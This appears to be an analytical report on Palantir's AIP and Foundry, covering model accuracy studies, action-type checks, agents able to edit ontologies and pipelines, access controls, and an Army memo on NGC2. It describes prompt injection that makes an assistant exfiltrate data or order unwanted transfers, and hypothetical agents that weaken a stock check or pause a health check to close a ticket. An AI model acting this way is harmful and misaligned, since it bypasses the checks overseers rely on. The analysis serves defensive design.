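Rumiantsau and Fokeev, who work for Cube, another vendor of semantic layers, tested a looser approach. They ran Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on 100 questions, one of which they later excluded. Each model answered every question twice, once with only the database schema and once with the schema plus a document of about 9,000 characters, in which an analyst had written definitions and conventions. With the document, accuracy rose from 45.5–50.5% to 67.7–68.7%. The improvement was clear for all three models, and the differences between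 them were not statistically significant.

The document also did some harm. Sonnet 4.6 got 30 questions right only with it and eight right only without it, though some of the eight may be chance, since each model had one attempt per question. Nearly a third of the answers were still wrong with the document, mostly on questions about things it left out, such as percentiles and correlations. Sonnet 4.6 also graded the answers, but it graded both conditions, so bias towards its own model family probably doesn't explain the gap.

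Rumiantsau and Fokeev mention a further experiment in which a model that had to look up equivalent definitions with tools did no better than a model with the bare schema. They give no details, so this is weak evidence, but it fits Palantir's advice to insert the context directly where possible. AIP's object query tool also makes the model find things step by step.

### Definitions in the prompt and checks in code

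A model can ignore a definition in its prompt. Pillai, who works at the car-services company Cox Automotive, tested what happens when software also enforces the definitions. His system gives the model approved definitions, permitted joins and the access rule for the user asking. Ordinary code then checks each query before it runs and sends a faulty one back to the model, up to three times. He compared this with three simpler set-ups, all using Claude Opus 4.8, on an invented car-dealer database and on real US vehicle-safety data.

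| What the model gets | Correct, invented data | Correct, real data |
|---|---|---|
| Table schema | 0% | 65% |
| Retrieved descriptions of tables and columns | 0% | 62% |
| Approved definitions | 50% | 68% |
| Definitions, joins, access rule and checks | 95% | 100% |

The zeros have the same cause as the error at Alder. In the invented company, "service revenue" counts only closed retail orders with posted charges at active dealers. The table schema doesn't show this, so a model can write valid SQL and still get every total wrong. Retrieving better column descriptions didn't help either. On the real data, where fewer answers depended on hidden conventions, the definitions alone added only three points.

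Pillai attributes the simpler set-ups' wrong answers to wrong filters and wrong scope, both of which change the totals. The set-up with definitions alone applied every required filter but never received the user's access rule, and without that rule a regional manager's total can wrongly include the whole country. The jump from 50 to 95% amounts to 37 more correct answers out of 82. The checks sent back queries on only nine questions, so they can account for at most a quarter of the jump, and at least 28 of the extra correct answers must come from what the model received in its prompt.

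Two other things make the 95% less impressive than it appears. The same code checks the queries and scores them for hallucinations, so zero hallucinations is partly built in. The reference answers for the invented data also came mostly from the semantic layer that the model used. The real data are a better test because Pillai wrote those reference queries by hand, but the real data cover only 40 questions.

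He then wrote 40 deliberately awkward questions about the vehicle data and ran them on four models. Many asked for quantities that nobody had defined, such as an "injury rate". The checks worked as intended, and no model left out a required filter or went beyond the user's access. But Opus 4.8 made up its own formula for "year-over-year change" in all three runs, so repeating the question would not have exposed the error. It correctly handled 86% of the questions that it should have declined or queried. Llama 3.3 70B, a much weaker model, also broke no access rule but got only 25% of its answers right.

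For AIP, this suggests that a builder can enforce a rule about reservations by writing it into a function or a derived property. But if an officer asks which depot is "most reliable" and the Ontology has no such property, the software has no definition to enforce. The model then has to detect the gap, and even a strong model sometimes invents a measure instead.

### Ontologies of concepts, and ontologies over documents

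In computer science, an ontology is usually a set of formally defined concepts and logical rules, and it need not contain any records. *Beyond Statistical Parroting*, a 2025 student project by Babaei Giglou, Burbach and colleagues, tested whether such definitions help a language model. The researchers put a well-known teaching ontology about pizza into the prompt and asked 51 questions, such as which pizzas contain both onion and pepper. They used six models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

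Most models did better with the ontology. Qwen2.5-72B's score rose from 45.7 to 60.3, and Qwen2.5-7B's score on simple facts about named pizzas rose from 51.2 to 82.3. But the smallest model's score fell from 39.7 to 34.7, and Llama-3.3-70B's score on questions that combine several conditions fell from 46.2 to 36.0. The format of the ontology also affected the results. Llama-3.3-70B scored 46.4 without the ontology, 55.2 with it in one format, and 39.7 with the same content in another. Builders might therefore want to test the format in which a tool returns objects to the model, as well as the content.

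Babaei Giglou and colleagues conclude that ontologies significantly reduce hallucinations, but their score can't show that. The score is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the model's answer and a reference answer, so a score of 60 doesn't mean that 60% of answers were right. "Alder has 260 free batteries" and "Alder has 170 free batteries" would probably score as very similar. A study that marked each answer right or wrong would be more useful for judging a supply assistant.

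The losses on logic questions suggest that software should do the deduction. *OA-RAG* (2026) describes a system that combines a language model with a program that draws formal conclusions from an ontology, and reports strong and consistent results on questions over three large real-world ontologies. Palantir similarly uses a calculator and functions for arithmetic and business rules.

Ontologies can also improve document search, the subject of most of Palantir's guide. *OG-RAG* (Sharma, Kumar and Li, 2025) uses an ontology to group the facts in a set of documents into clusters, then retrieves the smallest set of clusters that covers the question. Across four models, this increased the recall of accurate facts by 55% and the correctness of responses by 40% over other methods. These figures don't give the error rate. If they are relative gains, 40% could mean going from 50 correct answers in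 a hundred to 70, or from 10 to 14. The experiment is good evidence for organising documents around defined concepts, but it has little bearing on whether a model will pick the right stock property in a query.

### No public accuracy test of AIP

None of these experiments used Palantir's software. Searches of the web and of research preprints found no independent test of how accurately AIP answers questions, although customers may well have run their own and kept the results private. The forum posts can't be used to estimate an error rate, because nobody knows how many queries went well for each one that led to a complaint. The best available estimate comes from similar systems, and it depends heavily on what the builder set up. Accuracy approached 100% when someone had defined the relevant concept and software computed the answer, though these were small tests by parties with a stake in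 the results. With written guidance alone, it was between 50 and 70%.

Palantir holds that general benchmarks matter less than tests on a customer's own work. Constellation Research's *Palantir* quotes Sankar as welcoming an era "not one of bench maxing, but of bench making". Rumiantsau and Fokeev's test supports this view. Written definitions made a large difference to the results, while the choice among three leading models made almost none. A model's rank on a public leaderboard would therefore have been a poor guide. A brigade learns more from testing models on 200 of its own supply questions with known answers than from a leaderboard.

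Sankar also calls a customer's benchmark "a hill to climb", meaning something to optimise a system against. That is a sensible use, but scores on questions a team has tuned its system to answer will overstate how well it does on new ones. The brigade would need to hold back some questions to test the system on, and include some that the Ontology can't answer to find out how often the model declines. Customers could do this with Palantir's testing tool, AIP Evals. An outside evaluator could also give the same questions to a model with the object query tool and to one with plain tables, and count the five errors separately. Overall accuracy would count an invented depot and a mistaken 260 equally, although the officer is far more likely to catch the invented depot.

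## How predefined actions limit what a model can change

A wrong answer about Alder leads to a wrong shipment only if someone acts on it. In AIP, a model acts mainly by requesting a predefined action, so the harm it can do depends on how a builder defined that action. According to Palantir's *Action types*, each action is a single transaction, even when it changes several objects. Palantir doesn't date most of its documentation on actions and labels some of the features below as beta, so details may change.

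### What an action type contains

An action type for the battery order might be called "Request transfer". Its parameters would be a depot, a receiving unit and a quantity. Its rule would create a transfer object for the warehouse to work from, and its submission criteria would block some combinations of user, depot and quantity.

A rule can set a property to a parameter's value, the value of a selected object's property, a fixed value, or the current user or time. According to Palantir's *Rules*, whoever submits the action can't alter the fixed values, user or time. In "Request transfer", the builder could therefore have the software enter the officer's name and the time. A model then couldn't backdate the transfer, though it could still get the quantity wrong.

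By default, though, every property a builder adds to a rule gets its own parameter, and the submitter picks the value. An action type called "Edit depot" with these defaults would be just as predefined as "Request transfer", but it would restrict almost nothing, because a model could write any number into Alder's stock on hand.

The kind of rule also affects what a model can change. Suppose a model tries to change the stock at Elm, the depot that doesn't exist. A "modify object" rule works only on an existing object, so the request fails. A "create or modify object" rule makes a new object if the submitter hasn't selected one, and the builder can let the submitter supply its identifier. Elm could then enter the Ontology as a depot, and later queries would return it.

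Submission criteria are made up of conditions that each compare two values. In the example from Palantir's *Submission criteria*, an airline lets only flight controllers change the aircraft assigned to a flight, and only to an aircraft that is still in operation. A builder can require all, any or none of a group of conditions to hold. Every action type needs at least one criterion, according to Palantir's *Adding Action Security & Submission Criteria*, but a criterion that only checks who is submitting meets that requirement without limiting the quantity submitted.

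### From a request to a changed record

As with any other tool, the model outputs a request and the software runs it. AIP Logic adds a second barrier. Palantir writes that the Ontology doesn't change unless an action calls the function, even if the function itself contains a step that applies an action. For the battery order, the sequence might go like this:

1. The supply officer presses a button that submits an outer action, "Plan resupply", with the text of the order as its parameter.
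2. The outer action calls an AIP Logic function, which adds the text and the depot records to a model's input.
3. The model requests "Request transfer" with Alder, the brigade and 200.
4. AIP Logic runs the request and collects the edits that would result.
5. The outer action applies those edits once the function has finished.

If the button called the function directly, the software would run the middle steps without changing the Ontology. This protects the Ontology from a function that someone is still testing. Once a builder connects the function to an action, however, this protection no longer blocks any individual request.

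The outer action's submission criteria can check only who is submitting and that action's own parameters, and here the only parameter is the officer's text. The depot and quantity aren't specified until the model makes its request, so any limit on them has to be in "Request transfer" or in code.

Automations have been an exception to the rule about actions because they can directly run an older type of AIP Logic function that returns a list of edits. According to Palantir's *Staged writes in AIP Logic*, a beta mode requires automations to go through an action type instead, and Palantir plans to make this mode the default for new functions. In this mode, the software keeps the edits in temporary storage, where later steps of the same run can read them, and applies them together at the end.

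According to Palantir's *Staged writes*, if a function stops with an error, the software discards all the changes the function had staged. For example, if a plan takes 170 batteries from Alder and 30 from Cedar, and the Cedar step fails, the software also discards the Alder transfer, so the records never show only part of the order. Despite the similar name, staged writes wait only until the function finishes, whereas a staged action waits until a person accepts it.

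The new mode also lets a function call other functions and actions that make their own edits. In Palantir's example, a function creates a ticket from a support email and then applies a triage action. That action runs a second function, which assigns the ticket and edits related objects. A reviewer has to follow the whole chain of calls to find out what an action can change.

Chatbots have separate tools for actions and functions. The action tool runs an action either automatically or after the user confirms, according to a reply in *How does an Action Type Tool work in Palantir AIP?*. The function tool doesn't accept functions that edit the Ontology. In the forum thread *AIP Studio Agent Ad-Hoc Tool*, someone who seems to work for Palantir tells a user to wrap such a function in an action.

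Outside the chatbot, too, new object types accept user edits only through actions by default, according to Palantir's *Permissions*. A customer can reopen an object type to forms, direct edits and calls from other programs, though Palantir discourages this. Pipelines can still change objects without any action.

### The battery order under three checks

Suppose Birch's record still shows 240 batteries, and a model requests a transfer of 200 from a single depot. No depot actually has 200 free, so a perfect check would refuse the request whichever of the three depots it named.

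| Condition | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity at most on hand | Accepts (260) | Accepts (240) | Refuses (150) |
| Quantity at most on hand minus reserved | Refuses (170) | Accepts (240) | Refuses (150) |
| Same, and the last count at most three days old | Refuses | Refuses (nine days) | Refuses |

The condition on stock on hand doesn't catch the model's mistake of filtering on the wrong property. If the same builder misunderstood "stock" when writing both the query tool and the action type, the check would never catch the resulting error. Subtracting the reservations blocks the transfer from Alder but not the one from Birch, because the software compares 200 with the 240 in the record and has no access to the 120 on the shelf.

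The age limit catches the error at Birch because that error happens to come from an old count. If the storekeeper had miscounted this morning, the transfer would meet all three conditions.

The better conditions are also harder to build. Palantir doesn't describe a way to do arithmetic inside a condition, so "on hand minus reserved" seems to need either a property that the software has already calculated or a check in code. A moving three-day limit seems to need one of these too. Rules can record the current time, but Palantir writes that a builder can't use that value elsewhere in the action type.

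A free-stock property can also be wrong when several people request the same stock. "Request transfer" creates a transfer object but doesn't reduce Alder's stock on hand until the warehouse system reports that the batteries have left. Suppose one brigade's assistant requests 170 batteries in the morning and another brigade's assistant requests 170 in the afternoon. Alder's record still shows 260 on hand and 90 reserved, so the software calculates 170 free each time and accepts both requests. The depot has now promised 340 batteries when only 170 were free. The builder has to count open transfers as reservations to prevent this.

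Conditions also apply to each submission separately. If a brigade wants a senior officer to submit any transfer of more than 100 batteries, a model could request 100 twice and pass both times. This could happen without any intent to evade the rule, because a builder may have used AIP Logic's loop block, which can make edits for each item in a list, to split large orders among trucks. To limit the total, a condition would have to include the sum of recent transfers.

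An example in Palantir's *Use actions in Workshop* has a similar weakness. It is meant to ensure that a flight's new destination is a valid airport code, but it checks only for three capital letters, so codes that no airport uses also pass. Making users choose from a list of airport objects would exclude made-up codes, but a real code for the wrong city would still pass.

The software can guarantee that an action is valid, meaning that it meets every stated condition given the user, the parameters and the recorded data at the moment of submission. A valid action is correct only if it also does what the officer needs, given the actual state of the depots. Suppose the system lists 12 units that can receive batteries. After reservations are subtracted, the recorded limits are 170 at Alder, 240 at Birch and 150 at Cedar, which allow 560 combinations of depot and quantity. Across 12 units, there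 are 6,720 valid transfers, of which 6,160 send batteries to the wrong unit. If the condition checked only stock on hand, there would be 7,800 valid transfers, so subtracting the reservations removes only about 14% of them.

Changing the parameters limits the assistant more. The builder could replace the receiving unit with the brigade's request, stored as an object, and have the rule copy the unit from it. In Workshop, Foundry's tool for building applications, a builder can fill such a parameter from the user's selected row and lock the field. If the assistant's action works the same way, the assistant can choose only the depot and the quantity, which leaves 560 valid transfers, all to the right brigade. The officer loses some flexibility because the assistant can no longer redirect a shipment to a neighbouring unit.

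### Functions, webhooks and commands

When a rule can't express a change, the builder can hand the whole job to code. This is necessary to edit every object linked to the selected one, for example, or to calculate a new value from several objects. The transfer check might look like this:

```
free = depot.onHand - sum(open reservations and transfers)
if quantity > free: stop with an error
if days since depot.lastCount > 3: stop with an error
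create transfer(depot, request.unit, quantity)
```

Palantir's example for staged writes uses the same technique to refuse a negative salary. Code can enforce conditions that the standard form can't, but it can also change much more than the action's few input fields suggest. For example, one added line could delete every expired reservation at the depot, and the officer would see the same form.

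An action normally uses the version of the function that the builder selected. If the builder turns on automatic upgrades, the action uses each later compatible version. Palantir warns that people without permission to edit the action can then change what it does by editing the function. For example, a developer who removed the reservations from the first line above would replace the stricter check with the looser one wherever the action is used. However, the action fails if the new version attempts to edit other kinds of objects.

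Writeback to outside systems usually goes through a webhook, a request the software sends when someone applies an action. Palantir's *Webhooks* describes two settings.

| | Writeback webhook | Side-effect webhook |
|---|---|---|
| When the software sends it | Before it changes any object | After it has changed the objects |
| If the request fails | No object changes, and the user sees an error | The changes stand, and the user sees no error |
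| Number allowed per action | One | Several, in no fixed order |

With a side-effect webhook, the officer may see a success message and a new transfer object while the warehouse never receives the order. A writeback webhook prevents that, but Palantir notes that the outside request may succeed and the change to the Ontology then fail. The truck would leave Alder with no transfer recorded in the Ontology, and an assistant that checked an hour later could order the batteries again.

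The fictional Onyx company has to update five outside systems with one plan. An action can have only one writeback webhook, so if a single action sent each update separately, at least four would have to run as side effects. Whoever approved the plan wouldn't see if one of those side effects failed.

The order of events also affects where a check should go. The software sends a writeback request before it evaluates any other rule, probably including a function. If the free-stock check is in the function, the warehouse may already have an order for 200 batteries when the code refuses it. Palantir's documentation is slightly unclear on whether a builder can combine a writeback request with a function. One page states that no other rule may accompany a function, but *Explore other action types* limits this to rules that edit the Ontology. Submission criteria are a safer place for the check, because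 an action that fails them can't go ahead. A function that prepares the webhook's inputs can also stop with an error.

A smaller problem is that notifications can show outdated data. The software sends them after the edits but writes their text from the data as they stood before. If the action's code subtracted a transfer of 170 from Alder's stock of 260, a message quoting that stock to the storekeeper would still give it as 260, although the record already showed 90.

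A chatbot can also use commands, which involve no action type, to operate another application that the user has open, such as by moving a map or drawing a polygon on it. According to Palantir's *Use commands as tools in AIP Chatbot Studio*, the model picks the required parameter values unless the builder presets them. The user has to approve each command by default, but the builder can switch this off. Palantir describes no submission criteria for commands. The conditions in "Request transfer" would not stop a chatbot from drawing a closed area across the wrong road, even though a driver might plan a route from that map.

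### Agents that can change the limits

All these limits depend on definitions and pipelines that people maintain, and Palantir now lets language models edit those too. Two of Palantir's interfaces use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI systems to outside data and tools. According to Palantir's *Ontology MCP (OMCP)*, Ontology MCP lets outside agents read objects and run the predefined actions that an application exposes, so the checks above apply to it. Palantir MCP, by contrast, lets outside coding tools change the Ontology's structure.

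The third is AI FDE, an agent inside Foundry that builds on the platform from plain-language requests. FDE stands for "forward deployed engineer", Palantir's term for an engineer who works directly with a customer. Palantir (2025) introduced the agent in beta in the week of 17 November 2025.

| Interface | What a model may change | Documented review |
|---|---|---|
| Ontology MCP | Objects, through the exposed action types | The checks in each action type, and any approval that the customer adds |
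| Palantir MCP | Object, link and action types on a branch; new datasets; webhooks; health checks on data | A person must approve changes to types before they reach the main ontology |
| AI FDE | Pipelines, data connections, types and functions; it can also run actions | The user consents to changes, with exceptions on feature branches |

Palantir MCP has the clearer barrier. According to Palantir's *Data governance*, a person must approve every change to the ontology, including deletions, before it becomes part of the main version. Consistent with this, Palantir's *Available tools* lists tools for opening and closing a proposal but none for approving one. An agent trying to loosen the condition on transfers from Alder could therefore only propose the change. Agents may create datasets but not update or delete existing ones.

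The approval still depends on the reviewer's judgment. Suppose officers complain that the software keeps refusing transfers from Alder, and an engineer asks a coding agent to fix this. The agent might propose comparing the transfer quantity with stock on hand instead of free stock. The complaints would stop, and a busy reviewer could easily approve a one-line change that closes a ticket.

Other tools don't change the ontology's types. One can delete a health check on a dataset and another can pause it. Others create or update webhooks, or set up a network policy that allows Foundry to contact an outside address. Palantir writes that all its tools for making changes are either non-destructive or subject to human approval, so deleting a health check presumably needs approval, but the rule about proposals covers only changes to the ontology. If an engineer at Birch has set the nightly run to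 abort when counts are old and asks an agent to get the run working again, the agent could do so by pausing the check.

Palantir doesn't strictly reserve its two MCP interfaces for different kinds of agents. *Sample architecture* describes two outside agents that handle alerts. One creates alert objects through Ontology MCP. The other, AlertResolver, has access to Palantir MCP, and one suggested use is updating ontology types. The design mentions development work, so this access may be intended only for development. A customer who copied the design into daily operations would let an agent that resolves alerts propose changes to how alerts are defined.

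AI FDE can write pipelines and functions, manage connections to outside systems, edit object and action types, and run actions in one session, according to Palantir's *Modes and capabilities*. Modes such as "Ontology editing" or the read-only "Exploration" determine which instructions and tools the model gets. But the agent can change its mode mid-task and turn individual capabilities on or off, so a session that starts in Exploration may not stay read-only. The user's own permissions and the approval prompts are firmer limits.

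Palantir's *Security and governance* lists running an action and publishing among the operations that need the user's approval every time. Searching and reading need no approval. The software automatically approves file edits and dataset builds on a feature branch (a working copy for one change) but asks the user on a protected branch. Users can also approve a tool in advance for a whole session, but Palantir doesn't make clear whether this covers the operations that otherwise need approval every time.

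Palantir's *AI FDE* recommends branching for changes to the Ontology itself but doesn't require it. Without a branch, the safeguard seems to be the consent of the person who requested the change, who may be eager for it to work. Palantir MCP requires a proposal, which at least adds a separate review step, although under the rule as Palantir states it, the human reviewer doesn't have to be someone other than the requester.

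The easiest limit to change by accident is probably one that depends on a pipeline. Suppose the builder has written the condition on free stock correctly, and a pipeline calculates the free-stock property each night. An engineer asks AI FDE to simplify the pipeline, and the new version leaves out the table of reservations, so Alder now shows 260 free batteries. The action type hasn't changed, so there is no ontology proposal to review, and the software accepts a transfer of 200 because that is below the recorded free stock. The engineer's team can guard against this by protecting the pipeline's main branch and having the action type's reviewers review the pipeline too.

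## Whose permissions a model uses, and where they stop protecting data

Even with well-built action types, the software needs a rule for whose data an assistant may read and on whose behalf it may act. AIP Logic uses the permissions of whoever started the function, however the query is worded. Palantir's *AIP Logic* (copy of 30 August 2026) states the result in absolute terms: "The model can never see data the user is not authorized to read."

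This protection doesn't depend on the model's behavior, because ordinary software checks the permissions. But it limits the model only to what the officer is permitted to access, and according to Palantir's documentation, part of the protection ends once the software has returned the data.

### How the controls combine

Palantir's *Access control propagation* (copy of 29 August 2026) sorts Foundry's access controls into two types. Discretionary controls grant access to particular people or groups, and include roles and the policies that hide individual rows, objects or properties. Mandatory controls apply whatever a user's role is, and consist of markings, classification controls and organisations (boundaries between groups of users).

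A user must pass every control on a record to see it. Suppose a reservation at Alder carries a marking called "Operations", and a row policy shows it only to planners and supply officers. A planner without the marking can't see the reservation, and neither can a mechanic who has the marking. According to Palantir's *Ontology permissions*, if an object type relies on the permissions of its data source, the user must be able to view that source too.

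Classification controls, which protect government secrets, follow more complicated rules than ordinary markings. Palantir's *Classification-based Access Controls* (copy of 6 July 2026) groups the labels into categories, and the user has to satisfy every category. Let $C_k$ be the labels from category $k$ on the data, and $U$ the labels the user holds. In some categories the user needs every label, so $C_k \subseteq U$. In others one is enough, so $C_k \cap U \neq \emptyset$. An officer cleared for Secret who holds the British label but not the Canadian one can therefore read a Secret table released to Britain or Canada. If "Britain" and "Canada" were ordinary markings, the officer would need both.

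Foundry's classification controls are off by default, and configuring them requires Palantir's involvement. Where a customer uses them, every project and every raw dataset must have a classification. Each dataset has one classification for finding it and another for reading its contents. Someone cleared only to find a dataset can see its name, description and column headings, so a table called "Reservations for Thursday's river crossing" would reveal much of the information that the restriction on its rows is meant to protect.

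Palantir's requirements for changing data are fairly loose. For object types that accept edits only through actions, the submitter must be able to view the object type and its data source and must meet the submission criteria. Users can create objects that they can't view themselves. The screen for configuring an action type doesn't show the permissions on the object types the action edits, so the builder has to look up separately who will be able to read what the action writes.

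### When no user is present

An automation runs a function or an action when a condition is met, such as when a storekeeper's message arrives. It's possible that no user is signed in at the time. According to Palantir's undated page on automation permissions, the software uses the permissions of the automation's owner. It evaluates the condition, runs the function and checks the submission criteria as the owner, and the edit history names the owner as the editor. If "Request transfer" accepts only supply officers, the automation passes that check as long as its owner is a supply officer, regardless of who sent the message that triggered it.

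Anyone who edits an automation's condition or effects must become its owner, and later runs use the new owner's permissions. A small edit can therefore unintentionally change which data a model can reach. For example, a clerk's automation might have a model summarise each storekeeper's message together with related records. If an administrator adjusts the condition that triggers it, the model can then draw on records that the clerk was never allowed to see, although nobody has changed the prompt, the tools or any access policy.

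A customer can avoid this with a service user, an account that belongs to a registered application instead of a person. Palantir's *Third-party application ownership* recommends service users for continuity, because the automation keeps running when staff leave. They also seem safer, since a team can give the account only the permissions that one job needs. However, the documented set-up starts with an "unscoped" application, which the builder can narrow afterwards. In the forum thread *Run automations as a 3rd-party user with restricted scope*, a practitioner reports that after this narrowing, the next edit to the automation fails, because the service user owns the automation and needs permission to change it. A team might therefore leave the application unscoped and rely on the account's permissions alone.

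Project-scoped automations, which Palantir recommends for teams, are hard to combine with row policies. Palantir's *Automation history visibility and scope* says that the owner and everyone who views the event history must have access to all rows of a restricted view, Foundry's name for a table with a row filter. A team whose members may each see only their own brigade's reservations couldn't meet this requirement. In *Project-scoped automation permissions on objects with restricted view datasources*, a forum user asks what rights a project-scoped automation has over row-restricted objects and reports finding documentation only for user-scoped automations.

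### A restricted date reaches a driver

Palantir warns that row and column controls are enforced only when data is read. They decide what the software returns to a user or model, but the returned rows carry no tag that later code could use to apply the policy again.

Suppose 30 of Alder's 90 reserved batteries are for a battalion that will cross a river on Thursday. The reservation's "purpose" property records this, and a row policy limits access to the reservation to planners and supply officers. Transfer objects are open to warehouse staff and civilian drivers, who need them for their work. Assume for now that nothing has a marking.

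1. The officer asks why Alder can't send all 260 batteries. The model queries the reservations, and the software returns the purpose because the officer may read it.
2. The purpose is now part of the model's input. Palantir writes that such data can leave by any output path "with no remaining association to the source policy".
3. The model answers that 30 batteries are for a river crossing on Thursday. The officer is entitled to know that.
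4. The officer asks for a transfer of the free 170. The model fills in "Request transfer" and adds a helpful note: "Leave 30 for Thursday's river crossing."
5. The software confirms that the officer may submit the action and creates the transfer object. The note now falls under the access rules for transfers, and a driver can read the date.

Every permission check worked as designed, and the driver still can't open the reservation, but can now read its date in the note. A person could make the same mistake by typing the date into the note. The assistant makes it easier because it reads many records for each request and writes fluent notes without being asked. Palantir lists several other places where the source policy stops applying, including the return values of functions, pipelines that write to object types, exported files, and outside applications built with its software development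 kit.

A builder can prevent this leak without any access control. For example, the query tool could return the quantity reserved but not the purpose. The builder could also remove the free-text note from the action type, though the warehouse might need it for legitimate instructions.

### What markings add, and what they cost

Palantir advises customers to combine row and column controls with a marking or a classification control if the protection has to last after the data is read. Like markings, classification labels stay with the data. A column keeps its label when a pipeline copies it, and a derived dataset is at least as restricted as its source data. Palantir also recommends these mandatory controls for protecting model outputs.

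Its worked examples are less helpful on that point because they cover datasets, columns and resources inside an organisation's projects, and none follows a marked value through a language model into an object that an action creates. The same page says that the destination's access controls govern an action's edits. I therefore wouldn't assume that marking only the reservations would keep the driver from reading the note. A customer could test this with a made-up secret and a driver's account. Marking the data behind the transfer objects as well would be more certain to work, but drivers without the marking could then see no transfers. A separate object type for sensitive notes would avoid that.

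A project's classification restricts everyone who opens the project, but datasets built elsewhere from its data don't inherit it. Suppose a raw table classified as Restricted sits in a project classified as Secret. Only people cleared for Secret can open the table there, but a dataset built from it in another project inherits only Restricted, so people without Secret clearance may be able to read it. Ordinary markings on a project do pass to downstream datasets, so a builder who knows one system could easily misjudge the other.

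Propagation can also restrict too much. If a pipeline joins the marked reservations to the depot table to calculate free stock, the new depot table inherits the marking, and storekeepers without it can no longer see how many batteries Alder has. With classification controls, a project can have a maximum classification. If an upstream dataset receives a higher one, the data stay protected, but Foundry will not build the affected dataset or anything downstream in that project until someone resolves the conflict, and the depots' counts would go out of date in the meantime.

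### Authority the user really has

Inherited permissions can't prevent misuse of a right that the user holds. The officer is allowed to order transfers from any depot. If something misleads the model into requesting 100 batteries that nobody needs, the software carries out the request because the officer has permission to make it. It can't check whether the officer wanted the transfer. Security engineers call this a "confused deputy" problem, in which someone tricks a program into misusing its legitimate authority.

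Prompt injection is the best-known way to do this to a language model. It is text in the model's input, such as a retrieved document, that the model wrongly treats as an instruction. This can happen because the officer's question, the builder's instructions and a storekeeper's message all reach the model as one sequence of tokens. Training makes a model more likely to treat the message as data but doesn't guarantee it. Someone who can write to a text field but has no right to move stock might therefore influence an assistant that has that right.

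The risk is greater in an automation, where the model runs with the owner's permissions even though the sender of a message may have none, and nobody is watching the conversation.

Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) describe a related danger for confidential data in *Position*. Alice asks an assistant, which can retrieve anything she may read, to draft a reply to Bob's email. Instructions hidden in the email could make the model include some of that material in the reply in disguised form. The researchers report that such an attack can succeed even if people review both the email and the draft. Alice's permissions work correctly, but the system never checks whether Bob may see the material.

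They argue that input cleaning and output filters can't solve this because they are only probabilistic. A simple calculation shows the difficulty. If a filter stops 99% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 gets through is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63.$$

Real attempts aren't independent. A hundred copies of one failed message would probably all fail, while an attacker who learns from each failure could succeed more often than the formula predicts. A success rate measured on a fixed set of attacks is therefore a poor guide to how often a determined opponent would succeed, which is a particular problem for an army.

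A limit enforced outside the model holds however often prompt injections succeed. In the earlier example, in which the brigade's request fixed the receiving unit, an assistant could submit any of 560 valid transfers. A successful injection could produce any of those, but it couldn't send batteries to another unit or affect a depot the officer can't access. Filters are still worth having because they reduce how often anyone has to rely on these limits.

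For confidential data, Bhatt and colleagues propose that a model should use only content that everyone involved in the interaction may read. If $A(u)$ is the set of records open to user $u$, the model may draw on

$$\bigcap_{u} A(u).$$

When the assistant writes a transfer that drivers will read, this rule would exclude the purpose of the reservation. That would make the assistant less informative for the officer, so a builder might split the work between two functions. One could answer the officer's questions with the officer's full access, and the other could write the transfer from a few chosen properties. The split protects the data only if no text passes from the first function to the second.

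Foundry already applies a similar rule to notifications, sending each one only to recipients who can access all the object data in it. Palantir describes no comparable check on who can later read an object that an action creates. Bhatt and colleagues' rule prevents disclosure, but it doesn't stop an unwanted transfer that contains no secrets.

### Information-flow tracking

Computer scientists have a general method for both problems, called information-flow tracking. Every piece of data gets a label, and software works out the label of each result from the labels of its inputs. The labels have an order, so that any two have a least restrictive label that covers both, written $\sqcup$. If a model's input contains the documents $c_1, \dots, c_n$ with labels $\ell(c_i)$, the cautious rule gives its output the label

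$$L = \ell(c_1) \sqcup \dots \sqcup \ell(c_n).$$

For the supply officer's question, the model's input holds General stock records and one Secret reservation, so the answer is Secret. The note on the transfer would be Secret too, and software could keep it out of places where drivers can read it. Foundry propagates markings between datasets in much the same way, but information-flow tracking would continue through the model's input and output, where Foundry's row and column policies stop applying.

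The drawback is known as label creep. Once the reservation is in the input, even the sentence "Alder has 260 batteries" becomes Secret, although the model didn't need the reservation to write it. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, try to keep only the labels of documents that mattered to the answer. Their software measures how well the model predicts its original answer without the more restricted documents in the input. If the prediction quality drops by no more than a tolerance $\lambda$, the software runs the model again on the less restricted documents alone and gives the new answer the lower label.

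They measure quality by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between at each token. Suppose the sentence about 260 batteries has a perplexity of 1.20 with the reservation and 1.25 without it. With $\lambda = 0.1$, that difference is small enough for the software to relabel the answer as General. The perplexity of the sentence about the river crossing might rise from 1.2 to 9, because nothing else in the input mentions a river, so that sentence stays Secret.

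In a test on conversations of tool-using agents, this method gave a more permissive label than a baseline that had the model predict the label itself in over 85% of cases. Across the datasets tested, it found exactly the right label at least 75% of the time. When the label is wrong, it is usually too strict, because the second answer comes only from documents that the lower label allows. But the method assumes that the documents are labeled correctly, and running the model several times per answer takes more time and money.

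The same approach can label how trustworthy data is. A storekeeper's message from outside the network could be labelled low-integrity, and software could block any transfer request that depended on it. This addresses prompt injection without anyone having to recognise the attack. The mandatory controls that Palantir lists all govern who may read data, not how far to trust it. A builder can get part of the benefit by hand, for instance by not giving an action tool to the function that reads outside messages.

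### The Army's memo on its battlefield prototype

Permissions that a model inherits do little to protect data if the customer hasn't set them up properly. The US Army found serious gaps of this kind in 2025 in a prototype of Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a system that connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. The Army had awarded the defence company Anduril a $100 million contract to build it with partners including Palantir and Microsoft.

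On 5 September 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, chief technology officer in the office of the Army's chief information officer, signed an internal memo on the prototype. The news site Breaking Defense first reported the memo, and Pomerleau's *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* quotes its reference to "critical deficiencies in fundamental security controls, processes, and governance". Reuters later saw the memo too. Stone's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (2025) reports that Chiulli wrote that the Army should treat the system as a very high risk because an adversary was likely to gain lasting, undetectable access.

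Headlines named Anduril and Palantir together, but the findings that Stone reports didn't all concern the same software.

| Finding | Software concerned |
|---|---|
| Any authorised user could open all applications and data, whatever their clearance or need | The prototype as a whole; no company named |
| No logs recorded what users did | The prototype as a whole; no company named |
| One application had 25 high-severity vulnerabilities in its code | An unnamed third-party application |
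| Three more applications each had over 200 vulnerabilities awaiting assessment | Unnamed third-party applications |

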